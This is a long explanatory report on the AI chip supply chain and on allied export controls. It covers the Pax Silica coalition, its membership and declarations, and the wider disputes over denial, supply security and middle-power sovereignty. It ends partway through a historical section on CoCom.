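# How allied states coordinate AI compute: shared supply, export controls and the problems of keeping partners together

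## AI compute, who supplies it and how exports are controlled

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It consists of specialised chips, memory, networks and the data centres that house them. No country produces all of this alone. An American company designs the typical leading chip, a Taiwanese company manufactures it on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and Korean companies supply its memory. The finished product may be installed in Virginia or Abu Dhabi. States that want to keep a lead in AI, or a secure share of it, therefore have to agree on who may buy the equipment, who builds and shares it, and how to enforce those terms. Much of this bargaining is between the United States and its partners, and much of it concerns China, whose access to advanced chips Washington has restricted since October 2022.

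Governments concentrate on compute because it is the ingredient of AI that they can most easily control. Algorithms and know-how spread through papers and people, but compute is physical and comes from a narrow, specialised supply chain, as Egan (2025) points out in *Global Compute and National Security*. The usual counterexample is the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model about as good as one OpenAI had released some four months earlier, using far less compute than comparable Western developers. Egan replies that catching up is always easier than leading. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months, but going beyond the best existing model still takes exponentially more. On this account, chip controls delay rivals at the frontier but do little to stop older capabilities from spreading. R1 is in any case weak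 evidence about controls, since DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia H800 chips, which American rules did not cover until October 2023.

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million. Such totals soon become outdated. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's in-house chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *AI chips*, a running dataset from the research group Epoch AI.

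### From design to data centre

Chips designed by Nvidia, in California, provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supply much of the rest, and Huawei of China has a small but growing share. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives Nvidia more than 80%, but that is its share of the market for AI accelerators, not of all the computing power in place. Nvidia's engineers lay out the billions of transistors in an advanced AI chip with design software, a field in which MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists two other American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, as dominant. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it has to send its designs abroad to be manufactured.

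A factory prints a chip design onto silicon one layer at a time. It coats a wafer, a polished disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it with a lithography machine, etches the pattern into the surface and deposits new material. This cycle repeats dozens of times. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, a point emphasized in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. *AI Chip Supply Chain*, a guide by the campaign group PauseAI, estimates that one machine costs about $200 million. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines steer it with mirrors, which the German company Zeiss supplies. A Dutch licensing decision can therefore affect every advanced chip factory in the world, and in principle so can a German one.

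Japan's position is broader and less visible. Tokyo Electron makes machines for coating, etching and deposition, partly in competition with Applied Materials of the United States. Shin-Etsu and Sumco supply wafers, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supply photoresist. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous and undated web page, gives Japan about 55% of wafers and 70% of photoresists, but reliable figures are scarce and these are good only to an order of magnitude. In November 2026 the Japanese company Hoya ran short of mask blanks, the coated plates that carry the pattern inside an EUV machine. The shortage held back the most advanced chipmaking plans of South Korea's Samsung, according to the news digest seldon.report's *Ukraine knocks out 36% of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026). Samsung could not work around the shortage even though it is one of the three or four largest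 chipmakers in the world.

Most of these machines and materials go to Taiwan. According to Stanford HAI, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. This is the most complete dependency in the supply chain, and the only one located on an island that Beijing regards as its own.

The processor needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it working. High-bandwidth memory does this with stacked memory chips placed next to the processor, so that data travels only a short distance. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, which has trouble buying this memory, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without access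 to foreign memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into a single unit using a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks this packaging as one of three critical inputs, alongside advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory.

Other companies mount the finished units on boards, then assemble the boards into servers and racks. Much of this work is also Taiwanese. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that data-processing machines made up 33.5% of Taiwan's $574.3 billion in exports from January to August 2026. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross international borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer.

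The last stage needs land, electricity and a company to run the machines. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all sizes and kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Builders there now face limited grid capacity, slow permits and local opposition, as the Carnegie Endowment observed in June 2026, while the Gulf states offer energy and capital. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Most developers of frontier models rent their chips from companies like these, so American cloud services are also a chokepoint.

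China also has leverage. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to manufacture semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originates there. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, after tracing chips through national input-output tables to model a Taiwan crisis and a trade rupture.

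Saying that a state "holds" a chokepoint is a simplification, because its power over its own companies and its power over exports from its territory often cover different parts of the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and distinguishes where companies are headquartered from where production happens. Swiss companies have links to nine elements, but only one of those takes place in Switzerland. Four elements are located in Vietnam, though Vietnamese companies are linked to only one. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

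### Where the compute is

The best current figures on where advanced AI chips go come from customs records, because nearly all of these chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Using trade declarations and an estimate of China's own production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including Chinese-made chips) and some 18% to everyone else. The American lead is growing. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, because more of its chips are weaker models, which 何 attributes in part to export controls.

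Earlier estimates relied on lists of known computing clusters, compiled by researchers from public reports. These lists are incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated its Chinese figures as lower bounds. Cluster lists put the US share at almost three-quarters of the total in May 2025. The strongest reason to believe this estimate is that customs records, which are collected in a different way, have since produced nearly the same result.

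China's share is much less certain. The bank MUFG put it at 15% by combining data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5% of compute to Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership database and arrives at about 11%, but it measures compute in gigawatts, which gives more weight to less efficient chips. Smuggling could change any of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there.

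Counting chips by location or by owner also cannot capture who rents them. If a Chinese developer rents a server in Malaysia from a Malaysian company over the internet, the server adds nothing to China's share by either measure. For a government worried about what China can train, it is still Chinese compute.

Europe has little AI compute, and MUFG puts the European Union's share at less than 5%. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe contain less computing power than one cluster that Amazon has built for the AI company Anthropic. MUFG assigns another 5% to the rest of the world, which includes the Gulf, Japan, South Korea, India and South-East Asia. The remainder in the customs data is larger. Some of the difference may come from American-owned data centres abroad, which MUFG could well count as American because it is describing what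 the United States "controls".

The Gulf's plans are a better guide to its role in AI compute than its present share. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi planned to draw five gigawatts, along with what Egan describes as an arrangement for the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if each chip had only the computing power of one H100, a year's imports would equal about 3% of Stanford HAI's world total, and newer chips have several times that power. Epoch AI includes the campus's first gigawatt in its list of clusters, with OpenAI as the user, but calls its estimate of the computing power a very rough guess.

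### How an export control works

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending something abroad. Officials may grant the licence, attach conditions to it or refuse it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The rules cover the first shipment abroad, any later shipment between foreign countries, and transfers from one party to another within a foreign country. According to CSIS, a licence may be required because of the item, the buyer, the use or the service.

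Control by item is the oldest and simplest form of export control. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List that gives each entry a code and a technical description, and exporters check their product and its destination against the rules for that entry. In October 2022 BIS added four entries for high-performance chips and related machines and software. Since then, companies have needed a licence to sell a listed chip to China, regardless of the customer or purpose.

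A government can also restrict exports to particular buyers. The Entity List names companies, institutions and people that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to supply them, even with goods that it could freely sell to others in the same country. The list includes Huawei, the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, and Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment.

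Use-based controls cover goods that are not on any control list. For decades, American rules of this kind dealt with weapons of mass destruction. An exporter needed a licence for an ordinary valve, for example, if it knew the valve was going into a missile. In October 2022 BIS extended this approach to chip factories in China, so the same valve needed a licence if it was bound for a production line making processors at 16 nanometres or below, or memory beyond certain limits.

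The newest rule deals with the rented server in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires a supplier to have a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of chip power, and that networked data centres count as one. The rule applies even if the use changes later, so an operator that bought its chips for a local bank cannot simply lease them to a Chinese AI company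 the following year. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

Finally, a government can control services, even when nothing is shipped. Since October 2022, an American engineer has needed a licence to maintain a Dutch machine in a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. This is because BIS told all "U.S. persons", meaning companies as well as individuals, that such help could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction. CSIS calls this a novel judgement, and it stretches the original purpose of the power.

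The foreign direct product rule extends some American export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

### Why no state can do this alone

The United States holds some of the chokepoints in the AI compute supply chain and its partners hold others, so one state can undo another's export controls or cut off a partner's supply.

If Washington forbids Applied Materials to sell an etching machine to a Chinese chipmaker but Japan allows Tokyo Electron to sell a comparable one, the Chinese factory still gets its equipment and the American company loses a customer to a Japanese one. The industry calls this backfilling. After the October 2022 rules, an American official told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". In 2023 the Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment,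 and Japan did so for 23 types of it. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) describes worry in Tokyo about provoking Beijing and harming Japanese firms with many Chinese customers. China's ambassador to the Netherlands publicly warned that following the American policy would have consequences.

The November 2026 rule shows the opposite danger. It restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies, and it also requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. Within days Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times story summarised in seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026).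 Banks withheld about $500 million in credit from a Singaporean cloud company that had planned to lease capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The rule exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter reports the shipments, so a Singaporean cloud company needs a licence for the same chips that Amazon can install in Singapore without one.

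## Deciding what an allied arrangement is for and who joins

Who should join an allied arrangement depends on what it is for, and the governments and analysts involved have several purposes at once. The American chip rule of November 2026, for example, treats Singapore as a likely route for diverted chips. Yet Singapore helped to found Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and signed the coalition's latest declaration four days before the rule took effect. A government that mainly wants to keep chips from China has reason to see Singapore as a risk, while one that mainly wants a dependable supply chain among friendly states has reason to include it as a port and financial centre.

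### Denying a rival advanced compute

Supporters of denying compute to rivals argue that it is easier to withhold than ideas because its supply chain is narrow. They add that if advanced AI helps a state break into networks, plan military operations or design weapons, then selling a rival the hardware is close to arming it. They also point out that nobody can take the hardware back once it is running.

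They can also point to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei, which already produces only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does, could fall further behind without foreign memory. On this view, a bloc that controls such an input and sells it anyway gives up an advantage it may never have again.

Opponents reply that the scarcity created by controls gives Chinese buyers a reason to fund Chinese suppliers, which may help a future competitor grow. They also doubt that the controls are worth the cost, since older capabilities keep spreading while the companies that lose sales lose revenue immediately.

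### Securing supply and spreading American technology

A second group of officials worries more about China withholding supplies than about what it can buy. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who launched Pax Silica, calls this danger "weaponised dependency" in a speech covered by Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). A country that refines most of the rare earths chipmakers need can stop other countries' factories by withholding them. New mines and refineries take years to build and may lose money if the dominant producer cuts its prices. Friendly governments therefore have a reason to plan the investment together and promise to buy from one another.

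The American version of this purpose is partly commercial. If other countries build their AI on American chips, models and cloud services, American companies earn the revenue to develop the next generation and win the market before Chinese vendors can. The American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American AI technology abroad, has the same aim. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the State Department described the coalition as American AI diplomacy at its best, "building coalitions, shaping markets, and advancing national interests".

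That goal requires selling more, so it is in tension with denial, which requires selling less. For partners, replacing Chinese minerals with Australian ones diversifies supply, but replacing Chinese cloud services with American ones may only change which foreign government they depend on. In *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), Ding Chun of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that Europe could face American extraterritorial rules and pressure to buy American products. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter, but analysts in Washington have made a similar point.

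### Keeping middle powers from subordination

The fullest recent version is in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026). It concerns states such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union, which have substantial industry but cannot match either superpower. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, while Europe and its peers run scattered national projects worth a few billion each. Brookings warns that these states may keep their formal sovereignty but lose practical control of the systems that run their hospitals, factories and armed forces.

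Its best evidence is from June 2026, when a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for every user until the US government lifted the controls.

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure, testing and carefully governed datasets, while each keeps control of the applications built on top. They would concentrate on power grids, railways, ports, telecommunications and health care, where buyers care who controls the system and which country's law applies to it. Public purchasing would supply the demand. EU authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and Brookings wants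 participating governments to commit a fixed share of spending in chosen categories and open their tenders to one another's suppliers.

Under the plan, members would still buy American chips and could use Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, where they could adapt them securely. Brookings acknowledges that this would leave them far from self-sufficient. The plan would first build on Noetra, a Japanese industrial AI project that plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors, all under US jurisdiction. Brookings also expects American retaliation, perhaps through licence conditions on chips or pressure in security relationships. A middle-power group would therefore need Washington's tolerance, at least for some years, even though it exists to limit Washington's power over it. The cost, which Brookings puts at several hundred billion dollars, is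 another obstacle.

### Buying time for safety work

Some people who worry about losing control of advanced AI, or about its misuse, support a bloc for a different reason. They argue that developers in a close race will skip tests and release systems they do not understand, because any developer that pauses will lose the lead. A bloc that is two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. On this argument, chip controls are useful because they give developers time to be careful, and the lead has value only if the bloc uses some of that time for safety.

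Egan estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute would need about sixteen months to reach the leader's present level, and a rival with an eighth would need about twenty-four. Each further halving of the rival's compute adds only eight months, however much harder it is to enforce. This rough calculation of the lead from compute alone assumes that the rival has a fixed stock of chips and unrestricted access to better methods. Actual leads can be much shorter, as DeepSeek showed with R1.

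Critics reply that a bloc's lead can speed up the race it is meant to slow. China's leaders may see controls as a bid for permanent superiority, then spend more on their own programme and make it more secretive, which would make it harder for the American and Chinese governments to agree on limits. A lead over China also does not reduce competition inside the bloc. An American company that pauses for six months may stay ahead of every Chinese developer and still fall behind an American rival. Defenders answer that China would race in any case, and that it has more reason to negotiate when it is behind.

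The dispute is largely about whether the leader would slow down, and nothing in Pax Silica obliges anyone to. The nearest thing to a safety commitment among the coalition's founding principles is a line on "trustworthy systems". The governments that signed a companion statement in June 2026 promised to prefer growth to strict regulation. Safety diplomacy has taken place elsewhere, including through the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories affirm that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier models alone. A bloc meant to gain time for safety would need terms that Pax Silica lacks, above all an agreed way of deciding when its own developers should wait.

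### The case against blocs

Other governments would rather not have a bloc. They argue that AI's effects cross borders regardless of which states have signed an agreement, and that excluded states will have little reason to follow rules they did not help write or to report accidents to the group that excluded them. Poorer countries also have hardly any compute to protect and want to gain some. Before the United Nations' dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026, six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States took part at working level.

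China has built an institution on this argument, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. When the United States and its partners signed a new declaration in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Science and Technology Daily, an official newspaper, took the same position in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

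Beijing's motives are mixed. An American-led bloc would exclude China, and the new organisation helps Beijing present Chinese AI as an alternative to American technology. ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) adds that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as the common wealth of humanity. But the argument for inclusion does not depend on China's sincerity. If the worst accidents could start in either country, a body that lacks one of them cannot set rules for the cases that matter most. However, an inclusive body cannot deny compute to one of its own leading members, so it is no substitute for a bloc for anyone who wants to do that.

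### Different purposes, different members

| Purpose | Members it most needs | Members that add little or complicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a rival compute | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, with Germany for optics | States without a chokepoint, unless chips pass through them |
| Securing supply and spreading American technology | The United States, plus states with minerals, energy, capital, factories, ports or customers | Very few, since most states can offer something |
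| Middle-power capacity | Japan, South Korea and Europe, and later perhaps Canada, India, Britain and Australia | The United States as a full member, because the group exists partly to bargain with it |
| A lead to spend on safety | States that host frontier developers, plus the holders of chokepoints | States that neither train frontier models nor supply those who do |
| Inclusive rules | The United States and China, and states with little compute | None in principle |

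The same state can be essential for one purpose and marginal for another. Chile mines copper and lithium, so it matters to mineral supply, but it makes no lithography machines for export controls to cover. The Netherlands is indispensable to export controls but would be one contributor among many to a minerals fund. The Gulf states have energy and capital for data centres, which makes them attractive partners for spreading American technology, despite fears that Chinese companies will rent the machines.

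### Who has joined Pax Silica

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine initial members, adding the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The policy database Digital Policy Alert gives eight founders, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven signatories. Some of these counts probably include governments that attended the launch and signed later. The Netherlands, at least, appears on the list of countries that joined the following June.

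India joined in February 2026. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Sweden and Finland also joined between the launch and the summer. At a second summit in Washington in late June, ten more signed: the European Union, three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), Kazakhstan, and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama). That brought the total to 24, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The total counts the EU as well as several of its members that signed separately. By August, ITIF counted 25.

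These are the members one would choose to secure supply. Several of the later entrants have minerals, energy, money or a shipping route, but few control a step in chipmaking that a rival could not get around. The Netherlands and Germany clearly do, and it took six months to bring them in.

France at first opposed EU participation in Pax Silica. Euronews, cited by Tao, reported that French sceptics saw an attempt to "colonize Europe" and a contradiction of the EU's policy of "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as a contribution to tech sovereignty, and points out that the Commission had just adopted a package of measures that included a second Chips Act. The Commission could also tell doubters that the declaration was a political statement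 with no legal force. This probably made the declaration easier to sign, but it also means that signing it secured little.

The EU contains ASML but has no coherent industrial policy for semiconductors. Elcano sees a weakness in how Europe bargains and argues that American strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. The pattern of signatures fits that argument but does not prove it. Sweden and Finland signed before the Commission did, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed separately alongside it, so Washington can deal with each of them directly.

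Taiwan is the largest gap in the membership. Despite its importance in chipmaking, it attended the December 2025 launch only as a guest, along with the EU, Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It was not one of the seven founders or the ten members that joined in June. None of the founders has formal diplomatic relations with Taipei, and Beijing would protest strongly if Taiwan joined alongside sovereign states. Washington can still deal with Taiwan directly, and the foreign direct product rule already applies to TSMC. But partners that want to plan together for a blockade or an earthquake have to do so without Taiwan, where the factories are, as a full member.

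A separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, has wider support, with 35 signatories by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, and ITIF's description also includes wider access to AI and better digital infrastructure. A government can endorse light regulation without joining a supply-chain coalition, though headlines often combine the two lists.

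| Date | Document or body | Signatories or members | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | 7 | ITIF |
| June 2026 | Pax Silica Declaration | 24, including the EU | Open Magazine |
| July 2026 | World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 founders | Brookings |
| August 2026 | Pax Silica Declaration | 25 | ITIF |
| August 2026 | AI Opportunity Statement | 35 | ITIF |

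### What the signatories have agreed to do

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is less than two pages long, and its wording is noncommittal. The signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "seek" and "encourage". They share a vision of closer economic partnership in everything from mineral refining to frontier models, want to reduce "excessive dependencies", and support a trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors. Two passages come close to creating obligations.

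The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This may be the most attractive sentence in the text for a country such as India or the United Arab Emirates, but it commits the signatories only to try, and nobody has defined a trusted partner. If the United States refused a member a chip licence, the member could therefore complain of bad faith but not of a breach.

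In the other passage, on protection, the signatories accept that it matters to work together in enforcing "our respective policies", which are meant to keep outsiders from gaining undue access to sensitive technologies, or influence or control over them. The word "respective" lets each government keep its own rules, so Japan can help the United States catch a smuggler without adopting the American list of controlled chips.

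The declaration has no list of products, licensing rule, budget, secretariat or voting procedure. The words "China" and "export" do not appear in it. It does not forbid members from joining other organisations, which became important in August 2026. It also has no provision for expulsion, so it is unclear who could remove a member or on what grounds.

Funding might have given the declaration more weight. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure, and hoped private and sovereign-wealth investors would add more. The records examined for Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) do not show how much of the $250 million Congress has appropriated or the department has spent.

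In August the department also invited bids for an AI system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public notice listed total estimated funding as $0. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won an award. The discrepancy may be clerical, but partners would want to know whether it is before deciding how much to invest alongside Washington.

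### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a meeting that Helberg convened in San Francisco. The signatories were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In a press release quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the State Department said that the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

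The baseline consists mainly of two shared definitions. "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities essential to AI supply chains. They include technologies that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or otherwise endanger national and economic security. "Critical infrastructure" covers the physical and digital systems that support those supply chains and essential services, such as ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. Systems qualify if their disruption, hostile control or the exposure of their data could cause significant harm.

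Ten governments now describe the problem in the same words, which helps. But a company cannot look up its product in these definitions to find out whether it needs a licence, as it can in an export control list. Depending on how a government interprets "significant", the definitions might cover an EUV machine, a drum of photoresist or a container port's booking software.

The ten also proposed five working groups, on:

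- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The security and resilience group could eventually become a place to align controls. For now, the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and any specific measure depends on later decisions by the participants, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). 观察者网 also finds no common control list and no binding joint restriction on exports to China.

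Before the signing, EU countries complained of vague definitions, risks to their regulatory autonomy and the word "superintelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The State Department now writes of "Super Intelligence" where most governments write "AI". The wording matters because the EU's main law in the field regulates artificial intelligence and has no category called superintelligence. The worry about autonomy also has some basis, because one of the five working groups is to deal with innovation policy and the June statement had already contrasted growth with strict rules.

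The Financial Times reported at the time that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign within days. On 25 November Science and Technology Daily still counted only the United States and nine others.

### Whether members may also join China's organisation

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026 and also joined China's new organisation. Joining both was a reasonable hedge for a country that borders China, trades heavily with it and would also like American investment. The decision raised the question in Washington of whether Pax Silica membership rules out anything, such as joining China's organisation.

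On 14 August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a wider group than the Pax Silica coalition. In the draft, officials tell recipients that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment, unlike a membership subscription, and that a country cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters reported that countries that signed up to both would lose their place in the American-led coalition. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when or whether the department would send it. The department declined to comment. The draft is evidence of what some American officials wanted in August, but it is not a binding rule.

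An American official said that countries could not take part in both blocs and remain credible partners, according to ChinaTechNews. This is a serious argument, because partners in a secure supply chain share information about weaknesses, suspicious buyers and future investments. A government that also sits in a Chinese-led body may come under pressure to pass some of that information on, and other members will be less open if they suspect that it might. China replied that forcing countries to choose would hold back progress everywhere.

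Brookings raises a different objection, which concerns America's friends more than China's. The draft letter never names China, and "duplicative initiatives" could include a European, Japanese and Korean computing project unrelated to China. If so, the letter would restrict the independent capacity that Brookings wants middle powers to build. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the target as China's rival framework, which is surely the main one. Washington could remove most of the difficulty by confirming this in a single sentence.

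A more basic weakness is that the threat of exclusion works only if membership is worth something. So far, members have received a promise of effort, seats in proposed working groups and a fund of uncertain size, so Kazakhstan would give up little by leaving. If membership came with reliable access to advanced chips, leaving would be a much harder choice, but Washington would then have to offer the same access to everyone it wanted to keep.

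### A broad coalition or a narrow one

The value of an extra member depends on the arrangement's purpose. When the purpose is to secure supply, contributions add up. A new refinery in Chile makes the system somewhat safer even if Argentina never builds one, and a coalition of 25 can do more than a coalition of seven even if its members agree on little. When the purpose is to deny goods to a rival, the result depends on the least willing supplier, because it can sell what the others withhold (backfilling). A denial group therefore needs every capable supplier. Beyond those, it gains mainly from adding states through which smugglers might send the goods.

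Broad membership also makes governments less willing to put specifics in writing. A text that Argentina, Japan, Qatar and the European Commission can all sign will not name China or list controlled products, because some of them would risk a lot and gain little by doing so. A narrow group can be more exact, but its members bear the losses. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would give up Chinese customers for a security benefit that all the others share. Some in the US Congress would rather use a bill called the MATCH Act to press those countries than wait for consensus.

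One solution is to have several tiers, with a general statement for many countries and firmer commitments for a few. Pax Silica has drifted towards this, with 35 governments behind the AI Opportunity Statement, about 25 behind the original declaration and ten behind the San Francisco text. But the smallest group consists of the governments that were readiest to sign, not those that hold the most important chokepoints. It includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, but not the Netherlands or Germany, on which every EUV machine depends. Both could still sign. Taiwan would first need the other members to agree on wording that lets it take part.

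## Choosing a form: lessons from CoCom, Wassenaar and the coalition against Russia

The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration agreed on definitions, but they have no common list of controlled goods and no procedure for deciding who may sell what. A group that wants these could sign a treaty, join a large regime that decides by consensus, form a small group of supplier states (a plurilateral arrangement), or leave the United States to make a separate deal with each partner. Western governments have tried versions of all four since 1949.

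### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the Western system for keeping militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It ran from 1949 to 1994 and ended with 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno describe it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against trade with the East.

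CoCom delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, which included computers, software, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. Each government applied the lists through its own laws, licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders. Only the United States controlled its goods after their first sale abroad, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

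All CoCom members had to agree before a product went on the control list, as the economist Chad Bown explains in *The Return of Export Controls* (2023). They also had to agree before any member sold a listed product to the Soviet bloc, so one government could veto another's sale. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023) notes that the United States used this veto most often.

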